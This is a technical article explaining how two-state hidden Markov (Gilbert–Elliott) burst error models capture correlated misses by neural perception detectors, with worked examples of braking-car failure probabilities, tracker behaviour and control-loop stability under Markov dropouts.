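# Hidden-state burst error models for learned perception in probabilistic verification

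## Perception errors in a control loop and the independence assumption

Hidden-state burst error models describe how a learned detector, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images, makes mistakes over time. They assume that the detector's error rate depends on an unrecorded condition that lasts for a while, such as glare on the lens or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. The models treat this condition as a Markov process, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Engineers use them in probabilistic verification to compute how likely an automated vehicle or aircraft is to have an accident when its perception is sometimes wrong.

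Most formal work on vision-based systems uses a simple error model, often a fixed probability of error that applies independently in each camera frame. This keeps the computation small, but the result can be wrong by orders of magnitude because real detectors often fail for many frames in a row.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. For a car that must brake for an obstacle, the plant's state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. In each cycle a sensor takes an image, a detector turns the image into an estimate, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the command changes the plant's state, which changes the next image. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the cycle as four equations:

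```
o(t)   = g(s(t), e(t))     sensor
ŝ(t)   = h(o(t))           detector
u(t)   = π(ŝ(t))           controller
s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t))     plant
```

Here s is the true state, o the image, ŝ the estimate and u the command. The term e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather. It is the only source of randomness in these equations, since g, h, π and f are fixed functions.

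The goal of verification is to find the probability of failure within some horizon, meaning a limited number of steps. A failure is a violation of the system's safety property, unlike a perception error, which may do no harm. In the emergency-braking system from *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a car approaches a stationary obstacle, brakes only in response to a detection, and must always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. Every run ends when the car stops or collides, so the horizon is finite without anyone having to choose it.

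The running example is a simplified version of that system. A car approaches an obstacle, with five frames left before it is too late to brake. The detector misses 10% of frames, meaning that it fails to report an object that is there. A single detection is enough for the car to brake and stop in time, so the car fails only if the detector misses all five frames.

### Markov chains and model checking

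To compute a failure probability, one first turns the loop into a finite model, usually a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). A DTMC has a finite set of states, a starting state, and, for every pair of states s and s', a fixed probability P(s, s') of moving from s to s' in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, so anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state.

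The braking example needs seven states. Five of them, numbered 0 to 4, count the misses so far; the other two are "braking" and "late". From each numbered state the chain moves to "braking" with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the next number, or from state 4 to "late". In the notation of PRISM, a widely used model checker, the question about this chain is

```
P=? [ F<=5 "late" ]
```

which means: what is the probability of eventually (F) reaching a state labelled "late", within five steps? Such a question is a reachability query. The program answers it by working backwards. Let x(k, s) be the probability of reaching "late" from s within k steps. Then x(k, late) = 1 for every k, x(0, s) = 0 for every other state, and otherwise

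x(k, s) = Σ P(s, s') · x(k−1, s'), summed over all next states s'.

From state 4, with one frame left, the probability of failure is 0.1. From state 3, with two frames left, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and so on back to state 0, where it is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 approaches.

Probabilistic model checking does this kind of computation for any finite stochastic model and any property stated in a suitable formal language. It is useful when failures are rare. A simulator would need about 100,000 runs to produce one failure of this car, whereas the backward computation takes five multiplications.

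Some models also need choices without probabilities. If one cell of a distance grid covers every position between 20 and 21 metres, the next cell may depend on the car's exact position within the cell, which the model no longer contains. A Markov decision process (MDP) handles this by offering several actions in a state, each with its own transition probabilities. A scheduler is a rule for picking the actions. The model checker computes the minimum or maximum probability over all schedulers, and the maximum probability of failure is safe to report whatever the car's true position was.

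### Replacing the detector with a table

The controller and the plant are fairly easy to model as a Markov chain, but the sensor and the detector are hard to include because an image has too many possible values and the network may have millions of parameters. A common approach is to replace both with a table that gives the probability of each detector output for each plant state.

Engineers calculate the entries by running the detector on labelled images, sorting the results by true state and by output, and dividing each count by its row total. The counts before division form a confusion matrix, a standard product of testing a classifier. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built one for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, using 11,108 test images and three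 heading classes.

| True heading class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4748 (0.675) | 2139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| 1 | 91 (0.043) | 2010 (0.957) | 0 (0.000) |
| 2 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1017 (0.516) |

Write α(s, y) for the probability of output y in true state s. The chain's transition probabilities follow by adding up all the outputs that lead to the same next state:

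P(s, s') = Σ α(s, y), summed over the outputs y for which f(s, π(y)) = s'.

The method needs only the detector's outputs on a set of images, so the camera and the size of the network are no longer part of the problem.

The table can have as many rows as the data will support. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) splits its table by distance, because detectors do better on near objects, and counts an undetected object as "empty". For a braking car, such a table amounts to a miss rate for each distance band.

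### Where independence enters

The table doesn't record the order of the frames, so shuffling the test images would leave every count unchanged. The chain applies the table once per step, and the probability of a path through a Markov chain is the product of its step probabilities. The result is an independent error model, in which each frame's error, given the plant state, is independent of earlier frames.

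*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an example in which per-step probabilities are multiplied. A fast car has to stop for a pedestrian. In each of the first nine steps it slows down if the detector outputs either "pedestrian" or "other object", which has probability 12/15. In the last step it needs the correct label, which has probability 10/15. The probability of stopping is then (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a slip of the decimal point.) The ninth power is valid only if, after eight steps in which the detector gave one of these two outputs, the probability that it does so again is still 12/15.

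The loop equations also rely on the independence assumption. Peper and colleagues draw e(t) from a distribution at each time step, and the table treats each draw as independent of the earlier ones. This describes pixel noise well but weather poorly, because it lets rain start and stop between frames.

Errors that are independent given the plant state can still occur at a rate that varies with that state. In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues simulate each detection of an obstacle as a weighted coin flip, with probability 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.88 at 15 metres. Misses cluster at long range, but the plant state accounts for all of the clustering, so the table captures it and the independence assumption holds by construction. The assumption can fail when errors share causes that are missing from the plant state.

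For the braking car, the exact probability of five misses is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(five misses) = P(miss 1) × P(miss 2 | miss 1) × … × P(miss 5 | misses 1 to 4).

Independence sets all five factors to 0.1, and the result is 0.00001. The log-derived miss rate vouches only for the first factor.

### When the cause of a miss lasts

If low sun caused the first miss, the sun is still low in the next frame, so the second factor is larger than 0.1. The third is larger still, because two misses in a row make it more likely that something is wrong with the view. The 10% miss rate is an average over clear approaches with few misses and bad approaches with many, and almost all the failures come from the bad ones.

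The 10% miss rate alone barely constrains the probability of five misses in a row. If misses always came singly, that probability would be zero. If the cause of a miss always lasted through all five frames and blinded the detector completely, it would be 0.1, which is ten thousand times the figure under independence. Suppose instead that the miss rate r varies from approach to approach but stays fixed within each one, with independent misses at that rate. The failure probability is then the average of r⁵, which is never smaller than the fifth power of the average r and equals it only when r does not vary. For this car, ignoring a cause that holds throughout the approach can therefore only make the system look safer than it is.

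Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's test images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. If bright and dark runs are equally common, the average error rate is 27.4%. Treating errors as independent at that rate gives a probability of 0.0016 for five wrong heading estimates in a row. If the lighting instead stays constant through each run, and errors are independent only given the lighting, the probability is 0.0104, more than six times as high.

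Watson and colleagues also modelled bright and dark conditions separately in the closed loop. They computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over 40 time steps, if it starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. It was 0.030 in steady bright light and 0.551 in steady darkness. A pooled model, which redraws the lighting at every step, gave 0.307. That is far from the figure for either condition but close to their average of 0.29, which is the overall risk if bright and dark runs are equally common. So assuming independence does not always understate the overall risk. In the dark, the aircraft fails often enough that failure probably doesn't require a rare streak of errors. The braking car fails only after an unbroken streak, so the independence assumption gives a badly wrong figure for it.

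In simulated car-following runs in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the car avoided collisions more often as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021) argues that safety cases for perception in automated driving must account for hazards caused by sequences of errors. For instance, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. Because the perception component works frame by frame, the safety case needs an explicit expression linking frame-level probabilities to the probability of the sequence. This expression may change with conditions such as rain. Multiplying the frame-level probabilities is correct only if errors are independent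 across frames.

### Error history and hidden condition

One fix is to let the probability of an error depend on whether the previous frame had one. A labelled log records every hit and miss, so it is easy to count how often one miss follows another, and the chain needs only one extra variable to store the previous frame's result. This captures some of the clustering, but earlier errors do not cause the later ones.

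In the TaxiNet example, under the same assumptions as before, an error follows an error with probability 0.40. A model with one frame of memory therefore gives a probability of 0.0071 for five errors in a row, which is closer to the true value of 0.0104 than the 0.0016 obtained by assuming independence. It is still too low because the model uses 0.40 at every step, while the true probability rises towards the dark rate of 0.46 as each further error makes darkness more likely. The model is less accurate after a single correct estimate in the middle of a dark run, when it lowers the probability of an error in the next frame to 0.23 although the taxiway is as dark as before. Longer histories help, but a memory of k frames has 2ᵏ possible contents, and each needs its own count from the log.

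A hidden-state model represents the latent condition that causes misses as an unobserved state in the chain, which sets the detector's current error rate. In the simplest case this state is either "good" or "bad", and an outage is an unbroken stay in the bad state. Misses are frequent during an outage but not certain, so an outage may contain detections. Two misses in a row can also happen in the good state. The log therefore does not show when an outage began or ended, and whoever fits the model has to infer this from the pattern of hits and misses.

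## The two-state burst model and its use for detector errors

### Bursts on telephone lines

The chain with a good and a bad condition comes from Bell Laboratories, where engineers around 1960 wanted to describe noise on telephone circuits that carried binary data. The usual model corrupts each digit independently with a fixed probability, just as a confusion-matrix table does with frames. On real circuits, though, static and switching noise produced errors in clusters. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, therefore added a two-state Markov chain that runs alongside the data. In the good condition every digit arrives intact, and in the bad condition each digit is wrong with a fixed probability.

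Gilbert added the coin because real bursts contain correct digits among the wrong ones. As a result, nobody can recover the sequence of conditions from the sequence of errors. He printed a sample of 500 digits generated from random numbers. In parts of some long error-free runs, the chain was in the bad condition but every toss came up right. One apparent burst contained a brief return to the good condition. A detector's log of hits and misses is ambiguous in the same way.

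In such a chain, the dwell time in each condition has a geometric distribution, so the chance of leaving is the same at every step, however long the stay has lasted. Gilbert justified this for the good condition by arguing that if the clicks and pops that start bursts are unrelated, the times between them will be geometric. For the bad condition he offered only "mathematical simplicity". The assumption for the bad condition is also weak for detectors, since a parked van blocks the view for a fairly predictable time.

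He tried the model on two of the noisiest circuits from a large measurement programme. It fitted a long-distance circuit of more than 500 miles well, with a 0.003 chance per digit of entering the bad state, a 0.034 chance of leaving it, and an error rate of 16% while in it. Bursts on that circuit lasted 29 digits on average, and most of the digits in them were still correct. On the other circuit, which carried a local call, independent errors in about 0.5% of digits reproduced the run lengths without a bad state, so even telephone circuits had to be checked individually for bursts.

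Elliott (1963), in *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels*, used Gilbert's model to work out how well error-correcting codes would handle bursts. He also generalised the model so that errors can occur in the good condition too, and engineers call this version the Gilbert–Elliott model. In Gilbert's version errors occur only in the bad condition, so what follows an error doesn't depend on what came before it, and the gaps between errors are independent of one another. In Elliott's version, as *The Binary Regenerative Channel* (1968) notes, the length of one gap depends on the length of the last. Detectors need Elliott's version because they miss some objects even on a clear day.

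A few years later Fritchman extended the idea to any finite number of conditions, some of which never produce an error while the rest always do. Gilbert's model becomes a three-condition case of this scheme if the bad condition is split into "bad, digit wrong" and "bad, digit right". Adding conditions lets the model represent a mixture of short and long bursts, but it also adds parameters to estimate.

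### Shares, dwell times and correlation

Write p for the probability that a good condition turns bad from one frame to the next, and r for the probability that a bad one turns good. Let m_G and m_B be the miss rates in the two conditions. (The letters vary from author to author. Gilbert wrote P for p and p for r, which makes his formulas easy to misread.)

If x is the probability that the condition is bad in one frame, the probability for the next frame is

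x' = (1 − x)·p + x·(1 − r) = p + (1 − p − r)·x.

In the long run x stops changing. Setting x' = x gives the stationary share of the bad condition, which is the fraction of all frames that fall in outages:

q = p / (p + r).

The average miss rate is then m = (1 − q)·m_G + q·m_B. An outage lasts exactly n frames if the chain stays bad n − 1 times and then leaves, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹·r. The mean outage is therefore 1/r frames, and the mean stay in the good condition is 1/p frames.

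Subtracting q from both sides of the equation for x' gives

x' − q = (1 − p − r)·(x − q).

Whatever one knows about the condition now, the excess over the long-run share shrinks by the same factor in every frame, and after k frames it has shrunk by (1 − p − r)ᵏ. Misses inherit this decay from the condition. The correlation between a miss in one frame and a miss k frames later is

ρ(k) = C·(1 − p − r)ᵏ, where C = q(1 − q)(m_B − m_G)² / (m(1 − m)).

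C is the fraction of the frame-to-frame variation in misses that the latent condition accounts for. The rest comes from the separate random draw in each frame. C equals 1 only if the detector never misses in the good condition and always misses in the bad one.

The independent error model is a special case of the two-state model. If p + r = 1, the next condition doesn't depend on the present one, ρ(k) is zero at every lag, and the misses are independent with rate m. The pooled TaxiNet model was an example, since it redrew the lighting at every step. Misses are also independent if the miss rate is the same in both conditions.

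For the braking car, we can use p = 0.01, r = 0.09, m_G = 0.02 and m_B = 0.82, which are illustrative values, not estimates from a log. The bad condition then holds 0.01/0.10 = 10% of the time, and the average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. This is the same rate as before, so we could not use a confusion matrix to distinguish this detector from one with independent errors.

A good spell lasts 100 frames on average, and an outage lasts 11.1 frames, or a little over a second at ten frames per second. C is 0.64 and the decay factor is 0.9, so the correlation between misses in neighbouring frames is 0.576. The correlation is 0.22 after ten frames and about 0.03 after thirty. One miss raises the probability of a miss in the next frame from 0.10 to 0.62.

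### Two questions about five frames

The car fails if the detector misses in all five remaining frames. To find the probability of this, we track the probability that every frame so far was a miss and the condition is now good, and the probability that every frame so far was a miss and the condition is now bad. We multiply this pair by a matrix of miss rates M at each frame and by the transition matrix T between frames.

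```
         to good  to bad              good   bad
T = good [ 0.99    0.01 ]    M = good [ 0.02   0    ]
    bad  [ 0.09    0.91 ]        bad  [ 0      0.82 ]

P(five misses) = (0.9, 0.1) · M·T·M·T·M·T·M·T·M · (1, 1)ᵀ
```

The pair (0.9, 0.1) contains the stationary probabilities of the two states, which assumes that the last five frames start at a typical moment. The column of ones adds up the result. *On the Performance Analysis of Streaming Codes over the Gilbert-Elliott Channel* (Vajha, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for any pattern of losses, with one matrix for a lost packet and another for a received one.

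The first frame turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.018, 0.082). The transition to the second frame gives 0.018 × 0.99 + 0.082 × 0.09 = 0.0252 for good and 0.0748 for bad, and the second miss reduces these to 0.0005 and 0.0613. The remaining frames work the same way:

| Misses in a row | Condition now good | Condition now bad | Total | Probability of the latest miss, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
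| 1 | 0.01800 | 0.08200 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.00050 | 0.06134 | 0.0618 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.04577 | 0.0459 | 0.742 |
| 4 | 0.00008 | 0.03416 | 0.0342 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.00006 | 0.02549 | 0.0256 | 0.746 |

The failure probability is about 0.0256, or one approach in 39. This is about 2,500 times the 0.00001 calculated under independence with the same 10% miss rate. The last column contains the five factors that independence sets to 0.1. They settle near 0.746, which is the probability that the outage continues for another frame (0.91) times the probability that the detector then misses in that frame (0.82).

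Almost all of the risk comes from approaches that spend all five frames in an outage. The car fails about one time in four if the condition is bad in the first of the five frames, and about seven times in 100,000 if it is good. A model with one frame of memory, matched to the same miss rate and the same 0.618, would give a risk of 0.0146, a little over half that of the two-state model.

If the safety property instead forbids handing control to the driver, and the software does so as soon as one of the five frames lacks a detection, then a single miss makes the system fail. The probability of no misses is the same product with M replaced by a matrix of detection rates, 0.98 and 0.18. This gives 0.785, so the failure probability is about 0.21. Assuming independent errors gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, which is too pessimistic by nearly a factor of two.

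| The system fails if the five frames contain | Independent misses | Two-condition model |
|---|---|---|
| at least one miss | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| at least two misses | 0.081 | 0.113 |
| five misses | 0.00001 | 0.0256 |

Both models give an average of 0.5 misses per five frames. In the burst model the misses cluster, so fewer approaches contain any, but those that do contain more on average. With these parameters, bursts make failure less likely for a system that fails after a single miss and more likely for one that fails only after two or more.

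Designers of wireless links face the same trade-off. In *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, Nielsen, Leyva-Mayorga and Popovski (2019) sent small packets over a mobile (LTE) and a Wi-Fi connection for several days and counted a packet as lost if it took more than 38.25 milliseconds. Each connection delivered roughly 95% of packets in time. But their estimated parameters imply that LTE lost about four packets in a row, with about 56 packets delivered in time between runs of losses, while Wi-Fi lost packets one at a time, with about 19 delivered in time between losses. They concluded that LTE suits a service that any loss interrupts, and that Wi-Fi suits one that can tolerate a short gap.

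Communications engineers had another reason to treat independence as the cautious assumption. Gilbert showed that among all binary channels with a given error rate, the one with independent errors can carry the least information. Acceptance tests can also err toward caution. Chao (1973), in *Statistical Properties of Gilbert's Burst Noise Model*, found that the usual test, which assumes independence, rejects more low-error channels when errors come in bursts. If many users take turns on a bursty line, each user's digits are far enough apart for their errors to be nearly independent, and a code designed for independent errors works for each of them. The braking car can't spread its five frames over several minutes in the same way, because it needs them while the sun is in the lens.

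### What changes when the channel is a detector

Most current uses of the model concern packet networks, where the receiver can detect losses. In the measurement method that Nielsen and colleagues adopted to estimate their parameters, every packet is numbered, so the receiver can identify a lost packet by its missing number. Coding theorists call this kind of loss an erasure, whereas an error looks like valid data. Hamidi-Sepehr, Pfister and Chamberland (2013) point out in *Delay-Sensitive Communication over Fading Channel* that decoding is much harder with errors because the receiver doesn't know where they are.

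A miss is an error in this sense because the detector returns an empty list of obstacles, just as it does on an empty road. A controller can respond to a lost packet by holding its last command or slowing down, but an empty list gives it no indication that either is needed. In the closed-loop model, the command may therefore depend on the detector's current and past outputs, but never directly on the latent condition or on whether the current frame is a miss. Giving the controller access to either would make the modelled car safer than the real one.

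Detectors also make more kinds of errors than a telephone line does. In the binary channel that Hamidi-Sepehr and colleagues study, a 0 turns into a 1 as often as a 1 turns into a 0. A detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate can differ, and glare might raise both or only one. A detector can also report a real object in the wrong place. A natural extension replaces the single table α(s, y) with one table for each latent condition, α_G(s, y) and α_B(s, y), and the chain's state determines which one applies in each frame. For positions, each condition gets a distribution of position errors. The result is a hidden Markov model with richer outputs, and the formula for the share of outages doesn't change. The correlation formula holds for each type of error separately, with that error's rates in place of m_G and m_B.

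A telephone line has one condition at a time, but a camera may need several, because low sun affects the whole image while a van hides only one pedestrian. The braking example has a single obstacle, so this difference doesn't matter there. With two pedestrians, it matters whether they share a latent condition, because a shared outage makes the detector likely to miss both at once.

In Gilbert's model the noise doesn't depend on the message, but a detector's errors depend on the scene, for instance on the distance to the obstacle. The controller also changes the scene. A car that brakes behind a van stays behind it longer, which can lengthen the outage. Constant p, r, m_G and m_B leave out this feedback. They suit a short stretch, such as the last five frames, better than a whole approach, for which the parameters have to vary with distance or lighting.

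Burst lengths also differ between network links and detectors. Kozhaya, Decouchant and Esteves-Verissimo (2018), in *RT-ByzCast*, consider it very unlikely that a link in an industrial control system loses more than two messages in a row, so designers of such systems can plan for short gaps. An obstruction or a wet lens can cause detector errors for many frames, and nothing in the detector limits how long.

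The frame is also a less natural unit than the digit. Suppose the camera runs twice as fast, so that the car gets ten frames on the same stretch of road, while outages last as long in seconds as before. Under independence the failure probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, which greatly overstates the benefit of a faster camera. In the two-condition model it falls from 0.0256 to about 0.009. Even this is probably optimistic, because the model still treats misses within an outage as independent, although frames taken closer together look more alike. The parameters p and r therefore apply to only one frame rate, and changing it means re-estimating the miss rates as well as rescaling p and r.

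Using only two conditions also simplifies a gradual change. According to LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*, a teaching page from the Technical University of Munich, the model replaces smoothly varying interference with a few fixed levels. Glare also fades in and out, so the detector's miss rate presumably passes through values between 0.02 and 0.82. Extra conditions can approximate this transition if the log is long enough to estimate them.

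### A tracker that expects misses to persist

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, applied the same idea to object tracking. A tracker links detections from successive frames into objects and keeps a running probability that each object exists. Standard probabilistic trackers assume that misses and false alarms are independent over time. Motro and Ghosh knew of no earlier probabilistic tracker that allowed for correlation over time, although they thought it simple to add.

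Motro and Ghosh give each object a hidden yes-or-no feature, "detectable", that changes over time as a Markov chain. A detectable object produces a detection with probability D, and an undetectable one never does. In the terms used above, m_G is 1 − D and m_B is 1. Gilbert's model instead allows no errors in the good condition.

The tracker updates its belief about the feature after every frame. A detection proves that the object is detectable. After a miss, Bayes' rule lowers the probability d that it is detectable to

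d' = d(1 − D) / (1 − dD).

The Markov chain then moves d' part of the way back towards its long-run value before the next frame.

Their example comes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A distant black car, which the tracker has followed for some time, goes undetected for three frames and then reappears. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure of the car before the gap. If misses are independent with probability 0.05, a real car produces three in a row with probability 0.000125. That is much smaller than the 0.001 chance that there was never a car, so the probability of existence drops to 0.11. Under the burst model, with a long-run detectability of 0.95 and a half-life of one frame, a real car produces three misses in a row with probability of about 0.007, and the probability of existence stays at 0.875.

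In a safety calculation, the independence assumption makes a long run of misses look almost impossible, so the car looks safe. When a tracker has already recorded such a run, the same assumption makes it treat the object as absent.

Motro and Ghosh treated false alarms differently, reasoning that most come from stationary things seen from a particular angle. In one recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle. Their tracker therefore follows false objects as well as real ones and labels each "genuine" or "false". It assumes that false objects rarely move and usually disappear when the viewing angle changes. A tracker that instead assumes false alarms are independent becomes too confident when detections repeat. In a simplified calculation, after four detections in the same place, each with a confidence of only 0.15, it gives a probability of 0.998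 that the object exists.

A controller that brakes only after three consecutive detections is well protected against isolated false alarms but hardly at all against a false alarm that persists across frames. An error model that correlates misses over time but treats false alarms as independent would therefore underestimate how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

Motro and Ghosh tested the tracker on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles. They scored it by multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which falls with every missed object, false alarm and mistaken identity, and has a maximum of 100. They then removed each kind of persistence in turn:

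| Detector | Full tracker | Without persistent misses | Without persistent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a strong laser-based network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones, a lightweight laser-based detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| MonoGRNet (camera) with sparse laser data | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Modeling persistent false alarms added between 5 and 14 points, while modeling persistent misses added about one point or less. The second result doesn't show that misses are close to independent, because the tracker already estimates when one object blocks the view of another, and occlusion is a major cause of long gaps. Motro and Ghosh give this as a likely reason for the negligible gain with PointRCNN, along with the tracker's ability to use low-confidence detections. MOTA also counts errors over all frames, so a rare run of five misses barely changes it, but the braking car's failure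 probability depends entirely on such runs.

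## Stability of control loops under Markov dropouts

The braking car needs only one detection, but many control loops use every measurement to make a small correction. Lane keeping and cruise control that holds a fixed gap to the car ahead both work this way. During a run of dropouts (steps at which no measurement arrives), the deviation from the target may grow, and it shrinks again once measurements return. Control theorists can test, without simulation, whether the shrinking outweighs the growth.

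### The mean-square test

A Markov jump linear system is a linear system in which a Markov chain selects the matrix at each step:

x(k+1) = A_i · x(k), where i = θ(k).

Here x is a vector of deviations, such as the errors in gap and speed. The mode θ(k) moves from i to j with probability p_ij. The simplest loop has two modes. In one, the measurement arrives and the controller corrects the plant. In the other, the measurement doesn't arrive and the plant runs uncorrected. The matrices A_i already include the controller.

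The system is mean-square stable if the expected value of x·xᵀ goes to zero from every initial deviation and mode. If x has only one component, this expected value is the average of x². *Infinite-horizon Linear Optimal Control of Markov Jump Systems without Mode Observation* (2015) gives this definition and adds that the second moments of a stable system settle at a non-zero level if noise enters at every step.

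It isn't enough to track the average of x·xᵀ over all runs, because the deviation and the mode are related. A large deviation suggests that the loop has been without measurements for a while, in which case the next one will probably be missing too. We therefore keep a separate account for each mode. Let X_i(k) be the contribution to the second moment from those runs that are in mode i at step k. In one step, the matrix A_i transforms this contribution, and a share p_ij of the result moves to mode j:

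X_j(k+1) = Σ p_ij · A_i · X_i(k) · A_iᵀ, summed over the modes i.

The step is linear in the entries of the X_i, so we can write it as multiplication by a single matrix. The Kronecker product A ⊗ A turns the entries of X, stacked in a column, into the entries of A·X·Aᵀ. If we stack the entries for all the modes in one column, each step multiplies that column by a matrix 𝒯 whose block in row j and column i is p_ij·(A_i ⊗ A_i). The loop is mean-square stable if repeated multiplication by 𝒯 shrinks every column to zero, which happens exactly when the spectral radius of 𝒯, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. For two modes and two deviations, 𝒯 has eight rows and eight columns, and a computer finds its eigenvalues instantly.

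Statisticians use the same matrix to test whether a randomly switching process has finite variance, as *Spectral Characterisation of Covariance Existence in Markov-Switching Affine Recurrences* (2026) shows. If A is drawn independently at each step, the current mode gives no information about the past, so the second moment no longer has to be tracked separately for each mode. The test then needs only the average of A ⊗ A. *Linear Stochastic Systems with i.i.d. uncertainties* (2026) covers this case.

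### Stable and unstable loops with 10% loss

Suppose a loop has one deviation, which halves when the measurement arrives and grows by 5% when it doesn't. The squared deviation is then multiplied by 0.25 or by 1.05² = 1.1025. If the loop loses 10% of measurements independently, the second moment changes in each step by the factor

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.1025 = 0.335.

The deviation dies out within a few frames. In fact this loop would remain stable with independent losses of up to 88%.

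Now suppose the losses follow the two-state chain from the braking example, with p = 0.01 and r = 0.09, and that the loop loses every measurement in the bad condition and none in the good one. The average loss is still 10%. With only one deviation, each Kronecker square is a single number, and 𝒯 is

```
            from good             from bad
to good     0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475  0.09 × 1.1025 = 0.0992
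to bad      0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025  0.91 × 1.1025 = 1.0033
```

The lower right entry is already greater than 1, and the larger eigenvalue is 1.0036. The loop is unstable.

An outage continues for another frame with probability 0.91, and the squared deviation grows by a factor of 1.1025 in that frame. The product is 1.003, so each additional frame of outage contributes slightly more to the average squared deviation than the one before, and the sum over all possible lengths diverges. Most runs look harmless because an outage has to last 48 frames to increase the deviation tenfold, and only about one in 84 lasts that long. The instability comes entirely from the rare long outages, so it depends on the assumption that dwell times are geometric. If no outage could last more than, say, 30 frames, the contribution of each outage would be finite.

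The example is close to the stability boundary. Raising r from 0.09 to 0.094, which shortens the mean outage from 11.1 frames to 10.6, would make the loop stable.

The detector in the braking example has a miss rate of 0.02 in the good condition and 0.82 in the bad one, so it still produces some detections during an outage. We can account for them by averaging the squared gain over detections and misses within each condition. In the matrix, the good-condition average of 0.267 replaces 0.25, and the bad-condition average of 0.949 replaces 1.1025.

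| Detector, with 10% misses on average | Long-run factor per frame for the second moment | Mean-square stable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.335 | yes |
| Bursts, with miss rates 0.02 and 0.82 | 0.864 | yes |
| Bursts, with miss rates 0 and 1 | 1.004 | no |

Detections in 18% of frames during an outage are enough to stabilise this loop. In a fitted error model, the miss rate in the bad state therefore matters as much as outage length.

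### Estimating the state over a lossy link

Most of the theory on Markov dropouts is about wireless sensors. A sensor sends measurements over an unreliable link to a Kalman filter, which predicts the plant's state, corrects the prediction with each measurement and tracks the variance of its error. If a measurement doesn't arrive, the filter keeps its prediction and the variance grows.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, assumed that each measurement arrives independently with probability λ. For an unstable plant they proved that there is a critical arrival rate. Above it the expected error variance stays bounded, and at or below it the variance grows without limit from some starting points. If α is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the plant's matrix, the critical rate is at least

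1 − 1/α².

As in the scalar loop, a dropout has probability 1 − λ and multiplies the variance by α², so (1 − λ)·α² must stay below 1. The bound is exact if the plant has only one unstable eigenvalue, or if a single measurement determines the whole state up to noise. In other cases, Sinopoli and colleagues could only bracket the critical rate between this bound and a numerically computed upper bound. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later computed the critical rate exactly under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*.

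In one of the 2004 examples, the plant multiplies its state by −1.25 at each step, which gives a critical rate of 0.36. For the scalar loop above, which grows by 5% a step, the critical rate would be 0.093, so a filter that receives 90% of measurements is far above it if losses are independent.

After a run of dropouts, the Kalman filter's prediction is poor, so it gives the next measurement a large weight. A simpler estimator gives every measurement the same weight, and Sinopoli and colleagues analysed it as a jump linear system with two modes. For the same plant, with the weight that would be best if no measurements were lost, their formula gives a critical arrival rate of about 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the Kalman filter. A controller with fixed gains has a similar disadvantage after an outage because it responds to the first good measurement no more strongly than to any other.

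Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, replaced the independent losses with a two-state Markov chain in which the link delivers everything in one state and nothing in the other. They studied the error variance at the moments when the link recovers, which for a scalar plant is when the variance peaks. They called this the peak covariance. For a scalar plant it stays bounded exactly when

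α²·(1 − r) < 1,

where r is the probability of recovery from one step to the next. The failure probability p doesn't appear in the condition, and therefore neither does the average loss rate. One measurement is enough to bring the filter's variance down to a fixed level, however large it was before, so the only question is how far the variance can grow during an outage. With α = 1.05 and r = 0.09 the left side is the same 1.003 as before. The loop with total outages is therefore beyond the help of a better estimator, because nothing arrives during an outage for it to use.

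If losses are independent, 1 − r is simply the loss probability, and the condition reduces to the one for a critical arrival rate.

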